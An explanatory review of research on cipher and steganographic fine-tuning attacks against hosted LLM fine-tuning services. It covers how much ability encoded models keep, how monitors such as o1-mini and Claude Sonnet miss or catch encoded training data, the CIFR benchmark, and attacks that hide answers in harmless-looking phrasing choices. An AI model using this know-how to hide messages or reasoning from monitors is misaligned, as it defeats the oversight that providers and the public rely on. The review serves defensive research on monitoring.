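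GPT-4 scored 80.5% in the letter code and 84.3% in the steganographic one. In the letter code, it clearly beat Llama 2 70B, then a leading open model, and came close to GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's previous model, though both worked in plain English. Using the letter code therefore lowered GPT-4's score by about as much as its lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and an attacker today would compare the result with much stronger open models.

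The score also depended on the amount of training. With a tenth of the first-stage examples, GPT-4's score in the letter code fell from 80.5% to 67.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored close to chance even with the full set.

### GPT-4o and the problem of small tests

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, repeated both versions of the attack on GPT-4o and tested it on two sets of multiple-choice questions that really were forbidden, one about improvised explosives and the other about copyright theft.

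| Model | Questions | Letter code | Steganographic code | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1,172 on school science | 80.5% | 84.3% | Halawi and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 61 on explosives | 62.3% | 90.2% | Davies and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 39 on copyright theft | 100% | 94.9% | Davies and colleagues |

After a different attack that left the questions in plain English, GPT-4o answered 98.4% of the explosives questions correctly. With that as the plaintext baseline, the model lost about 37% of its ability when using the letter code and about 8% when using the steganographic code.

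Multiple-choice tests make such losses look smaller than they are, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-way questions right. Suppose GPT-4o could answer a share *k* of the encoded explosives questions and guessed the rest. Then

*k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4 = 0.623

and *k* is about 0.50. On this estimate, GPT-4o could use only about half of what it knew when it worked in the letter code.

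Which code reduces performance more depends on the question set, and Davies and colleagues also found no consistent ranking of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini scored 80.3% on the explosives questions in the letter code, 18 points above GPT-4o, or 11 more correct answers out of 61. Chance could explain part of the gap, and so could differences in how well each model responded to fine-tuning.

Halawi and colleagues suggest that the steganographic code scored higher on school science because GPT-4 reasons better in the language it learned from. That code is made of ordinary English words, whereas the letter code breaks words into strings the model has rarely seen. The explanation also fits the explosives questions, but not the copyright ones, where the letter code had a perfect score.

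All of these tests involve choosing an answer, while most real requests ask for a page of text or a working program. One result from Halawi and colleagues suggests that a model that is better at choosing answers may not be better at writing long ones. They trained a second version of the letter-code model in a different way, and it scored higher on ARC-Challenge, at 84.0%. But when GPT-4 judged the two models' longer answers to 100 harmless prompts, without knowing which model wrote which, it preferred the original's 58.2% of the time. That is a narrow margin for 100 prompts, and GPT-4 judged style as well as accuracy.

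### Larger models usually lose less

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* tested models of different sizes on ARC-Challenge, in plaintext and in a letter code. The gap between the two scores was smaller for larger models, though the researchers caution that this trend may not hold for stronger models or harder tasks. Llama 3.1 8B reasoned too poorly in code to be useful to an attacker, so they used the 70B version for their main experiments. Even that model could not work in RSA or the autokey cipher.

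Later work on stronger models mostly supports the trend. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) claims that models keep more than 95% of their ability after such an attack. In its own tests, the strongest model keeps 95–97%, but one with 14 billion weights keeps 89–93% and one with eight billion keeps as little as 53%.

The broadest measurements come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 attacks, 19 of which used ciphers, on five multiple-choice tests centred on biology. All 28 worked through prompts alone, so the models had no training in the codes. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its score on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as possible before answering.

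Ciphers alone probably reduce ability by more than these averages, because the other nine attacks reduced it only slightly in the stronger models. But a model fine-tuned on a code has had practice that these models lacked. Most of the 28 attacks also fail to get past the filters Anthropic now uses, so a code that barely lowers a model's ability does not necessarily hide anything.

An attacker cares about how much ability the model has left. Even under attack, Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five tests than an unattacked Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range Claude model. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on a loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe.

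Nikolić and colleagues had found a year earlier that more capable models did not lose less ability under attack. The difference may come from the attacks they tested. None of the eight used a cipher, and the ones that reduced ability most had another language model rewrite the request, which can lose or distort part of the question. A more capable model can't recover information that the rewrite removed. A cipher keeps every letter, so a model that can decode it recovers the whole question.

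### Reading a code and thinking in it

A model working in code may be unable to read the question, or it may read the question and then reason badly.

Weaker models seem to fail mostly because they can't decode the question. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three Claude models and found that successful decoding correlated closely with correct answers (0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Haiku 4.5 also lost about as much on tests of factual recall as on tests of reasoning, which would make sense if it often didn't understand the question.

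For the stronger models, the loss grew with the amount of reasoning a test required. Zhu and colleagues estimated that amount by how much a model's plaintext score improved when it could reason before answering. The improvement was one percentage point on a test of biological facts and 25 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 12.0% on the first test and 21.8% on the second. This pattern is suggestive at best, because there were only five tests and they also differed in subject and length. In a preliminary trial on a longer, multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40%.

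Multiple-choice scores are least informative about tasks with many steps, which most serious misuse would involve. A model can often work out the answer to a multiple-choice question internally and write a single letter in code. On a longer problem, it normally writes out its working so that each step can build on the one before. In code, it has to write every step in a form it can read back without mistakes. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo, Sleight and Roger, in which models could translate a cipher accurately but struggled to reason when writing their steps in it.

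Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, separated these skills. One of their tasks was a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and the model has to follow it through a series of moves. They compared three abilities:

- hiding a message that the model already has inside ordinary text
- working through a problem in a code that is obviously a code
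- working through a problem inside text that reads as an answer to some other question

Models learned the first two through prompting, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which is the method hosted services usually offer. For most tasks, they learned to reason inside innocent-looking text only through supervised fine-tuning, and some never did. Where supervised fine-tuning worked, it took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as learning to hide a message. Models could learn by all three methods on one cover task, which made hiding especially convenient.

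In the prompting experiments, the models encoded the first few steps correctly and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those early steps internally and then wrote them down, rather than using the hidden text to reason. Even reasoning in an obvious code was hard without training. Of the prompted models, only GPT-5.5 did better at the shell game that way than when it answered immediately.

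*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) reports a similar result using prompts alone. Claude Opus 4.5 could hide a list of eight single digits in an ordinary answer without a mistake. But when five recent models had to solve a problem and hide their working at the same time, they did no better than when they wrote a row of full stops before answering. Each generation of Claude Opus has been better at hiding a given message, but the newer GPT-5 models scored lower than GPT-4.1, partly because they refused more often.

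These findings are consistent with GPT-4's score of 84.3% on ARC-Challenge in the steganographic code. That code only had to hide whole words, in order, in lines of plausible English, and those lines did not have to answer a question of their own. ARC-Challenge also needs little written working. The findings suggest that on harder problems an attacker has to trade ability against disguise. A model can more easily learn to reason in an obvious code, which a provider could block as unreadable, than in prose that would pass for a normal answer.

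A model could avoid much of the loss in ability by decoding the request, reasoning in plain English and encoding only the final answer. But the provider runs the model, so it could read that reasoning. Opus 4.6 lost little ability on average when it thought at length before answering, and a provider monitoring that thinking might see the decoded request if the model wrote it out.

### Stronger attackers and stronger monitors

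As models improve, attackers need less training to teach them a code, and may eventually need none. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* reports that newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can learn a code from the prompt, sometimes with the help of examples. If so, restricting fine-tuning would not stop attackers from using invented codes.

Learning a code this way is different from breaking one. The model in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* was trained to infer letter tables from matched examples, and it also inferred letters that the examples did not cover. The models in *Rashid* did not know the underlying language and could not undo a letter code even with step-by-step instructions.

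The provider may also have matched examples in the customer's own training file. In 2024, GPT-4 could not work out the code from encoded samples, but a year later Davies and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could decode samples from both of the original codes.

Whether scale helps the provider as much as the attacker therefore depends on which model does the monitoring. Monitors have to process every message, so providers have a reason to use small, cheap ones. A provider that used Haiku 4.5 to monitor Opus 4.5 would miss messages in any code that only Opus 4.5 could read.

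## Can a stronger text monitor recognise or decode the encoded data?

OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged almost none of the encoded requests, but a provider could replace it with a large language model prompted to look for codes. That model might catch an encoded message by decoding it, or only by detecting that it looks odd. Most experiments don't separate the two, but the difference matters because a monitor that flags odd-looking text could also flag honest customers whose data looks odd.

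### Harmful, unreadable and strange

A monitor can separately judge whether a piece of text is harmful, unreadable or strange. Text is harmful if its meaning breaks the provider's rules, so a monitor has to understand the text to make that judgement. Text is unreadable if the monitor can't work out what it means, and strange if it differs from what customers normally send.

Under the rules of the provider that banned gardening advice, "Water the plants" is harmful, but readable and ordinary. The same message encoded with the letter table, "kqmvd mzv jcqxmb", is harmful, unreadable and strange. The note about the storm on the balcony is readable and looks ordinary. A furniture shop's stock code, such as "OTB-180-W", is harmless but unreadable without the shop's catalogue.

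A provider with a better monitor will find fewer files unreadable. How strange a file looks depends instead on what other customers send. A protein sequence stands out among customer service chats but not among files from biology labs.

Content classifiers score text only for harm, not for whether they can read it, so they give gibberish the same low scores as harmless text. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 labelled 91.1% of the undecoded letter-code answers "unclear", but it could do so only because Halawi and colleagues had given it that option.

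### The CIFR benchmark

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduced the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR), a fixed set of tests for comparing defences. CIFR measures how many attacks a defence catches and how much that defence hinders honest customers.

To represent honest customers, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on six harmless datasets. Two taught it to chat and follow instructions, two taught it about proteins, such as how to predict what a protein does, and two were for distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers. The researchers also ran 57 smaller fine-tunes, one for each subject in a general knowledge test. They gave each tuned model questions in its own field, which a monitor should let through, and harmful AdvBench requests in plaintext, which a monitor should flag. They included the harmful requests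 because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

CIFR's attack set consists of the seven encoded attacks on the same model: three letter tables, ASCII, a code that replaces each letter with its grid position, the 2024 steganographic scheme and a close variant of it. The test messages are AdvBench requests written in each model's code.

Some defences learn from examples, and a defence trained on a particular code might recognise only that code. The researchers therefore kept three codes out of the training examples. The held-out letter table and the original steganographic scheme were each closely related to a training code, but the letter grid was not. The text monitors were not trained on any of the codes, so all seven were equally new to them.

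### What the text monitors caught

Besides the moderation classifier, the researchers tested a large model that no customer had fine-tuned, an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They told it to look for encoded or hidden harmful content as well as openly harmful content, gave it an encoded request as an example of unsafe text, and told it to mark anything doubtful as unsafe. The researchers acknowledge that these hints gave the model an advantage in the test.

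Claude Sonnet flagged every request in the five codes that look like gibberish, but only 80.7% of those in the original steganographic scheme and 45.8% of those in the variant. Its average over the seven codes is 89.5%, but attackers choose their own code, so the lowest score better indicates how well the monitor would protect a provider.

Davies and colleagues tested two monitors on the GPT-4o models they had tuned with the two original codes. Both monitors used o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. One checked each exchange against OpenAI's published rules for its models. The other looked for anything suspicious, including exchanges so unusual that they might be attempts to get around a safeguard. The rule checker flagged 13–33% of the exchanges, and adding the suspicion monitor raised the share to 66–77%.

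The table puts these results together. The two teams used different questions, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Monitor | What it had to flag | Letter tables | Steganographic codes | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | Harm | 0% | 0% and 0.2% | CIFR |
| o1-mini, checking rules | Harm | 13–20% | 31–33% | Explosives and copyright theft |
| o1-mini, checking rules and suspicion | Harm or strangeness | 67–72% | 66–77% | Explosives and copyright theft |
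| Claude Sonnet | Harm, including encoded content | 100% | 45.8% and 80.7% | CIFR |

On the original steganographic scheme, detection rates range from 0.2% for the moderation classifier to 80.7% for Claude Sonnet. GPT-4 flagged 9% of the answers in 2024. Differences in the monitors' instructions probably explain much of this spread, since o1-mini caught more than twice as many exchanges when it was also told to look for suspicious ones.

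Davies and colleagues then asked their monitors to explain their verdicts. The rule checker had flagged 13–33% of exchanges, but mostly for a reason unrelated to harm. It mistook the encoded reply for a plain one and concluded that the model had ignored an instruction to answer in code. Davies and colleagues regard these flags as errors and expect that a rule checker without this fault would flag almost none of the exchanges.

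The suspicion monitor made the same mistake, and when it flagged an exchange, that was usually why. It let others through because its instructions never defined "suspicious" and because it trusted the instructions attached to the conversation, which the customer could have written. In one explanation, it wrote that an uncommon cipher was unusual but that this did not make the exchange suspicious. Davies and colleagues note that such explanations do not always reflect how a model reached its verdict. They suspect that a better monitor would flag nearly all exchanges in both codes, but they did not build one. Claude Sonnet's results on CIFR support this for letter tables but count against it for steganography.

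OpenAI's own screening also flagged the explosives questions that Davies and colleagues submitted in the steganographic code, probably because dangerous words were visible in the verse. Davies and colleagues then trained the model on the encoded copyright questions alone, and it still answered 90.2% of the encoded explosives questions correctly.

### Decoding the message

A monitor that can decode a message can judge whether it is harmful, without having to treat strangeness as a warning sign. In 2024, GPT-4 could not work out the letter code from 25 samples. When Davies and colleagues replaced o1-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and left the monitors' instructions unchanged, the rule checker flagged both codes at a much higher rate. Its explanations suggest that it had decoded the text. For one letter-code question, it described methods of copying material from websites in bulk and named particular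 programs, details it could hardly have guessed without decoding the question.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less successful with the replies and often failed to identify them as encoded. The replies were answers to multiple-choice questions, and in the letter code each was a single letter, too short to decode on its own. The questions were long, around 200 words in the example Davies and colleagues print, and 28 letters are enough in principle to break such a code. AdvBench requests are single lines, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have decoded fewer of them. A provider screening a training file could make up for short messages by analysing all the rows together, because they share one code.

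It is also unclear how reliably Claude 3.5 Sonnet decodes the data, since Davies and colleagues print one decoded sample for each code and give no success rate. They nevertheless write in the abstract of their published version, *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), that data from earlier attacks "can be easily flagged as suspicious". Their o1-mini monitor missed between a quarter and a third of the exchanges, so flagging the data easily would require the better monitor they expected.

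Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, and there seems to be no public test of how well the strongest 2026 models would detect encoded training data. Zhu and colleagues' finding that stronger Claude models decode more ciphers suggests that they would do better. But a tuned model also gets better at its own code. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a code that replaces pairs of letters with other pairs. Some of the reasoning concerned a trigger hidden in a computer program. The researchers then measured how much the encoded reasoning helped different models to find the trigger. They call the difference between the tuned model and a monitor the steganographic gap:

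gap = what the tuned model learns from the encoded text − what the monitor learns from it

After little training, monitors built on ordinary GPT-4.1 got more out of the text than the model that had written it, so the gap was negative. With more training, the gap became positive for every monitor tested. This supports Halawi and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning gives the tuned model an ability that the provider's own models lack. But the experiment used reasoning instead of training files, and a monitor can understand less than the tuned model but still enough to flag the text.

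The attack also works on newer models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* repeated it with four codes on two open models, including Gemma 4 31B from 2026.

### Honest customers with strange data

A provider that can't decode a file could reject it for being unreadable or strange. Like a language check, this would stop codes that look like gibberish, but it would also turn away honest customers, such as biologists with protein data. The provider might also reject engineers' machine logs and companies' private formats, which a monitor cannot have seen.

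Private formats are the hardest case because training a model on one can closely resemble the first stage of an encoded attack. Suppose the furniture shop wants a model that turns its stock codes into descriptions, so that "OTB-180-W" becomes "Oak table, 180 cm, white". Its file consists of harmless rows that teach the model a code. Unlike a letter table, which can express any message, stock codes can only describe furniture. A provider could check whether a customer's code can express arbitrary messages, but this would not settle every case, because a rare language can express them too.

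Because attacks are rare, even a detector that accurately flags unreadable files would mostly flag honest customers. If ten uploaded files contain encoded attacks and another 200 are harmless but unreadable, only one rejected file in 21 is malicious. The provider would do better to have staff look at the 210 files or to ask those customers what the code means. A shop, for example, could send the catalogue that explains its codes, and the provider could then decode the rows and screen them for harm. This would not help with steganography, because the provider would have no reason to ask about text that reads as ordinary verse.

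CIFR offers some encouraging evidence on false alarms for protein data. Claude Sonnet scored 99.6% and 99.7% on the two protein tests, even though it was told to mark doubtful cases as unsafe. It probably recognised the sequences, since protein data is common in scientific text, and the tasks gave it some context. It would have neither advantage with a private format, and CIFR doesn't test private formats, logs or rare languages.

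These scores are accuracies, not false positive rates. The test for each harmless fine-tune mixes ordinary questions with plaintext harmful requests, so a wrong answer can be a false alarm or a missed attack. Claude Sonnet's worst result was 83.0%, on an ordinary chat dataset. The monitor could have flagged anywhere from none of the ordinary questions, if every error was a missed attack, to at least 17% of them, if every error was a false alarm.

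The difference matters if the provider counts flags per customer. An attacker who sends ten requests in the hardest code would almost certainly raise a flag. At a false positive rate of 17%, an honest customer with ten requests would also have an 84% chance of raising one, if the flags are independent.

Under OpenAI's one-row rule, even rare false alarms would lead to many rejected training files. A provider could instead reject a file only when the share of flagged rows reaches a set minimum, but customers can change that share by adding other rows.

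Asking a monitor to look for suspicious text also seems to make it less accurate on ordinary English. Davies and colleagues checked their monitors on OR-Bench, a set of questions that tests whether a system is too cautious. On training examples, the rule checker was 99.0% accurate and the suspicion monitor was 94.3% accurate. They had refined the monitors' instructions on the same questions, so accuracy on new ones may be lower.

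### Encoded but harmless

A more basic problem with CIFR's results for text monitors is that the benchmark includes no innocent uses of a code, because CIFR deliberately leaves the harmless use of a cipher-trained model undefined.

| | Harmless message | Harmful message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plaintext | Tested on the harmless fine-tunes | Tested on the harmless fine-tunes |
| Encoded | Not tested | Tested with seven codes |

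Every encoded message in CIFR is harmful, so a monitor that flags all text that looks encoded would score 100% on the five gibberish codes without decoding anything. A monitor that decoded and understood every message would get the same score. The benchmark can't distinguish the two because it contains no harmless encoded messages, such as a cake recipe.

Claude Sonnet's perfect scores on those five codes could therefore come from decoding the text, from noticing that it was encoded, or from both. Noticing is the more likely explanation, because its instructions presented encoded text as a sign of danger. The lower scores on steganography fit this explanation, because there was less on the surface to notice. The figures from Davies and colleagues have the same limitation, because their encoded questions were all about explosives or copyright theft. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs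 against Cipher Attacks* proposes probes that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. These scored above 99% on average, but on the same one-sided set of encoded messages.

CIFR doesn't include customers who taught a model a code for an honest reason, and these are the people a provider might wrongly block. There is a case for leaving the harmless use out, because someone who has trained a model on encoded harmful examples is an attacker, and a provider loses nothing by blocking that customer's harmless encoded requests as well. But a provider that sees an encoded file doesn't know whether the customer is an attacker.

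Researchers could test whether a monitor decodes messages by teaching models a code with only harmless data, sending them harmless encoded messages and counting how many the monitor flags. A monitor that decodes the messages would let most of them through, while one that reacts to unusual text would flag nearly all of them.

Such a test would also have to determine whether a model that has only learned a code is safe, and the evidence on this differs between models. GPT-4 complied with about a quarter of encoded harmful requests after the harmless first stage alone. In the newer open models that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* tested, the first stage raised harmful replies only slightly, if at all. If most models behave like GPT-4, providers have reason to restrict the teaching of codes even when the customer is honest, but if they behave like the open models,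 blocking every code would burden honest customers considerably and prevent little harm.

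## What if every single sample is harmless on its own?

A monitor can notice encoded text even when it can't decode it. But Davies and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, built attacks in which every training example and every later conversation is a harmless exchange in ordinary English. They argue that pointwise detection cannot stop such attacks, however capable the monitor is.

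### A message in the choice of words

Davies and colleagues call an attack pointwise undetectable when each of its samples is both benign and unsuspicious. A sample is benign if the customer's request and the model's reply both follow the provider's rules. It is unsuspicious if the model would have been fairly likely to write the same reply before fine-tuning.

Every sample in an attack can be harmless on its own if two assumptions hold. The first is that some harmless requests contain harmful text. For example, a moderator may want abusive posts sorted, or a historian may want a propaganda leaflet translated. OpenAI's 2024 rules for its models allowed requests to translate, summarise or classify such text, provided that the answer added no significant new information. The second assumption is that a model has several natural ways to phrase the same harmless answer and uses the same few across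 questions.

The variety of phrasings matters because a choice between them can carry a message. Suppose someone asks the furniture shop whether the oak table comes in white. The shop could reply in any of four ways:

- "Yes, it does."
- "Yes, we have it in white."
- "It does come in white."
- "Yes, white is available."

All four mean the same thing, and none is odd. But if the shop's owner and a friend have agreed that the four replies stand for spring, summer, autumn and winter, the friend can ask about the table and learn when to plant tulips. A choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂(*n*) bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. Each reply about the table therefore carries

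log₂(4) = 2 bits.

Fine-tuning can set up the same kind of agreement between a customer and a model. The agreement links phrasings to meanings, and this link is visible only across many exchanges.

A pointwise monitor gives the same text the same verdict, whoever sent it. If an attacker's exchanges look exactly like those of honest customers who make the same kind of request, then for that kind of request

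true positive rate = false positive rate.

If an attacker's exchanges matched honest traffic exactly, a monitor that caught 90% of them would also flag 90% of the honest ones. A stronger model could decode some encoded data, but it would not help here. Real attacks match honest traffic only approximately, since a tuned model may use some phrasings more often than before, but a monitor can't detect a change in frequency from a single exchange.

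### Accuracy and flags

Davies and colleagues trained GPT-4o with two versions of the attack through OpenAI's service, and its screening accepted the training files. They tested the models on the same 100 questions about explosives and copyright theft used for the encoded attacks. None of them was in the training files. Each model answered every copyright question correctly and missed one explosives question. In one of the two cases, the researchers judged the missed question to be ambiguous.

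The rule checker, which had flagged 13–33% of the encoded exchanges, flagged none of the 100 exchanges from one version of the new attack and one of 100 from the other. With samples this small, a monitor that flags nothing could still have a true flag rate of up to about 3%.

Adding the suspicion monitor hardly affected one version, but it cut the other's scores to 82.0% on explosives and 87.2% on copyright. Davies and colleagues call these flags errors because the forbidden text in the request triggered them, and they wanted the monitor to allow harmless requests that contain such text. But in an explanation they print, the monitor flagged the request as a possible attempt to get around a safety filter, which it was. The flag is an error only if the provider wants to serve honest customers whose requests look the same.

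A provider could ban forbidden text from training files. Davies and colleagues tested two versions of the attack that trained on harmless general-knowledge questions instead, and the models still answered 69–98% of the forbidden questions correctly before any monitoring. One version no longer met their own definition, because its training replies were not ones the original model would naturally have given. In both versions, requests to the finished model still contained the forbidden text. To stop the attack this way, a provider would also have to refuse such text during use, which would turn away the moderator and the historian.

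### How much a choice of phrasing can carry

A multiple-choice answer fits into one reply, but a page of instructions does not. A 500-word message has about 2,500 letters. Over long passages, each letter of English carries only about one bit, somewhat less than the 1.5 bits in the codebreaking estimate. The message therefore contains about 2,500 bits, and at two bits per reply it needs

2,500 ÷ 2 = 1,250 replies.

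A program sending one request a second would finish in about 21 minutes, so the number of requests would not stop an attacker. Errors are a bigger obstacle. If each reply is right 98.4% of the time, as on the explosives questions, about 20 of the 1,250 will be wrong. Reaching one bit per letter requires compressing the text, and a single mistake in compressed text can garble much of what follows. Correcting the mistakes would take extra replies.

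Davies and colleagues sketch a simpler scheme for free text that spells out the answer one letter per reply, without compression. A 500-word answer would take about 3,000 replies, counting spaces. They did not test the scheme, and they note that it may reduce the model's ability. Either way, the provider would receive thousands of similar requests from one customer, which it could easily notice by counting them.

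Short answers need far fewer replies. Five replies can distinguish 4⁵ = 1,024 possibilities, more than enough to specify which day of the year to plant tulips. The method therefore works much better for getting a single fact or choosing between known options than for getting a manual.

### How fundamental is the limit?

The paper's original title claims "fundamental limitations" in defending fine-tuning services. The published title narrows this to pointwise defences, which fits the evidence better because the attack is designed only to evade monitors that keep no memory of earlier samples.

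Davies and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only multiple-choice questions. Their attacker also had similar questions with known answers to train on, although the results with harmless training questions suggest the attack does not need them.

They suspect that the model found the task easy because fine-tuning only gave it a new way to report answers it had already worked out. If so, the attack bypasses refusals but adds no knowledge, so it would extract nothing from a model that had never learned the subject. It would probably also work less well on problems that need written working, because the monitor can read any steps the model writes in plain English. Models have so far struggled to reason in disguised text, as the experiments with hidden working showed.

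Davies and colleagues do not consider this "the most practical attack", so they do not expect it to increase risk in the short term. A code would work better for an attacker who wants long answers, and an attacker who can use an open model needs neither method.

Making a monitor better at understanding text will not solve the problem as long as the monitor judges each exchange alone and the provider accepts harmless requests that contain forbidden text. The word "fundamental" is still justified for that limit. The provider can change either condition, but doing so has drawbacks.

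### Judging many samples together

A provider holds the customer's whole training file and can keep a record of later conversations, so it can look for a pattern that no single sample shows. In principle, it needs very little data. Suppose someone suspects the arrangement about the oak table and knows the right season for each of 20 exchanges. The chance of the phrasing matching all 20 by luck is 1 in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion. Even if they had tried a million guesses about the arrangement, a full match would be strong evidence.

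Guessing correctly is the hard part. The signal could lie in some feature of the replies other than their exact wording. To check for it, the monitor must also know the answers to the forbidden questions, which a model trained to refuse may not provide. Legitimate files contain patterns too. The shop may want short replies about tables and longer ones about sofas, and a monitor that flags every regular link between questions and phrasing would flag that file.

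Davies and colleagues add that training files can be very large and that a customer can have many unrelated, harmless conversations with the model. They also found that GPT-4o mini could learn a less regular arrangement, which makes the attack harder to detect from a small subset of the data, with only a small rise in unusable answers. They leave the limits of this kind of detection to future work. Egler and colleagues consider these datasets the hardest to detect, and they give an auditing agent the whole file and let it question the tuned model.

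### Changing the training itself

A provider could also leave the customer's file alone and change how the model learns from it. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Dual-Reference SFT (supervised fine-tuning), which uses two extra models for comparison. One has its safety training intact, and the other was deliberately made unsafe by training it on harmful data.

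For each word or part of a word in an example answer, both reference models estimate how likely that word is. If the unsafe model considers it much more likely than the safe one does, the method treats the word as harmful and learns little from it. With *p* for the safe model's probability and *q* for the unsafe model's, the formula simplifies, at the settings An and colleagues use, to roughly

weight = 2*p* ÷ (*p* + *q*), with a maximum of 1.

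Suppose the safe model of the provider that banned gardening advice gives the word "prune" a probability of 0.01, and its unsafe model gives it 0.19. The weight is then 0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 0.1, so the tuned model learns a tenth as much from that word as it normally would. If both models give "white" a probability of 0.3 in a sentence about a table, the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual.

An and colleagues tested the method on training files with harmful questions and answers, in readable English, placed inside harmless examples. This made the examples harder for ordinary monitors to catch. The table shows the share of harmful requests each tuned model complied with, first after ordinary fine-tuning and then with the defence. BeaverTails and HEx-PHI are both collections of harmful requests.

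| Model | School maths examples, HEx-PHI test | School maths examples, BeaverTails test | Chat summary examples, HEx-PHI test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.2% → 1.3% | 37.7% → 2.9% | 77.2% → 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.2% → 33.3% | 54.5% → 26.5% | 83.3% → 40.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.5% → 42.0% | 59.7% → 19.0% | 90.0% → 75.4% |

The defence helped in all nine tests, but it brought compliance below 3% in only two, both on Llama 2, the oldest of the three models. The loss in performance for honest customers was modest, with scores on the maths and summary tasks at most about four points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly higher.

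An and colleagues did not test the method on encoded data, and the formula gives reason to doubt that it would work there. They warn that the method fails when the two reference models don't differ, for example because the attacker uses a kind of harm that the unsafe model never saw in training. If neither model has learned the customer's code, the two should give a harmful encoded word similar probabilities. The weights would then stay close to 1, and the tuned model would learn the encoded data almost as it would in ordinary fine-tuning. The same should happen with pointwise-undetectable data, because both reference models would give high probability to each of the four replies about the oak table.

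Other defences try to make the model resistant before anyone tunes it. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen methods that aim to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour, or to make it lose its general ability if it does. They argue that each method prepares the model for a limited attacker, such as one who trains only briefly. To test this, they applied six of the defences to four open models, then trained each defended model on openly harmful data at three training speeds, for much longer than is usual against such defences.

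All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT's usefulness scale, which runs from 0 to 1. At the fastest speed, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B finished between 0.515 and 0.527, against 0.528 for the undefended one. One defence held on one model, Zephyr 7B, where the score never rose above 0.069. But before the attack, that defended model scored 42.5% on a test of general ability, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, and they caution that the defence that held might fail under even longer training.

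In these experiments, the attacker downloads the weights and can train for as long as he likes. A provider of hosted fine-tuning can limit the amount of training and apply a defence throughout, as Dual-Reference SFT does, so the results don't show that the same defences would fail there. All the attack data was readable, so the experiments didn't test encoded attacks either.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) scales up the simulated attacks in a model's safety training and tests the result against attackers who change their training settings. It measures harm with AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI, all collections of plaintext requests. A defence that passes such tests might still fail on encoded requests, for the same reason ordinary refusal training does.

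### Limits on any filter

Davies and colleagues demonstrated their limit by attacking a real service. Other researchers have tried to prove limits that hold for any filter, which requires stronger assumptions.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is acceptable. Since language models can read and write programs, no filter can judge all of their inputs and outputs by what those programs do. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real machines, because it assumes a computer with unlimited memory.

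Their result on output filters does cover text of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, that the user may know any such code, and that a forbidden message stays forbidden when encoded if its reader can decode it. Suppose the provider allows the sentence "The table comes in white" but forbids "Prune the roses in March." Some reversible code turns the second sentence into the first. Since the user might know this code, the provider would have to forbid the sentence about the table too. The same argument applies to every other allowed sentence, so a consistent provider must allow everything or nothing.

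The argument depends on what a user might know, but a real provider can consider how likely the user is to know it. Hardly anyone who reads about a white table has a code that turns the text into advice on roses, and someone has to set up such a code before it is useful. In an encoded fine-tuning attack, the provider has the training file that sets up the code. The theorem therefore shows only that a filter can't be certain from the output alone, not that it can do no better than chance.

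Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack closer to the pointwise case. A user asks in separate conversations for harmless pieces of something forbidden, then puts them together. Even perfect screening of each conversation would miss this attack, though the user must already know how the pieces fit. The researchers conclude that providers should treat filtering as a computer security problem and use measures like access controls and user monitoring.

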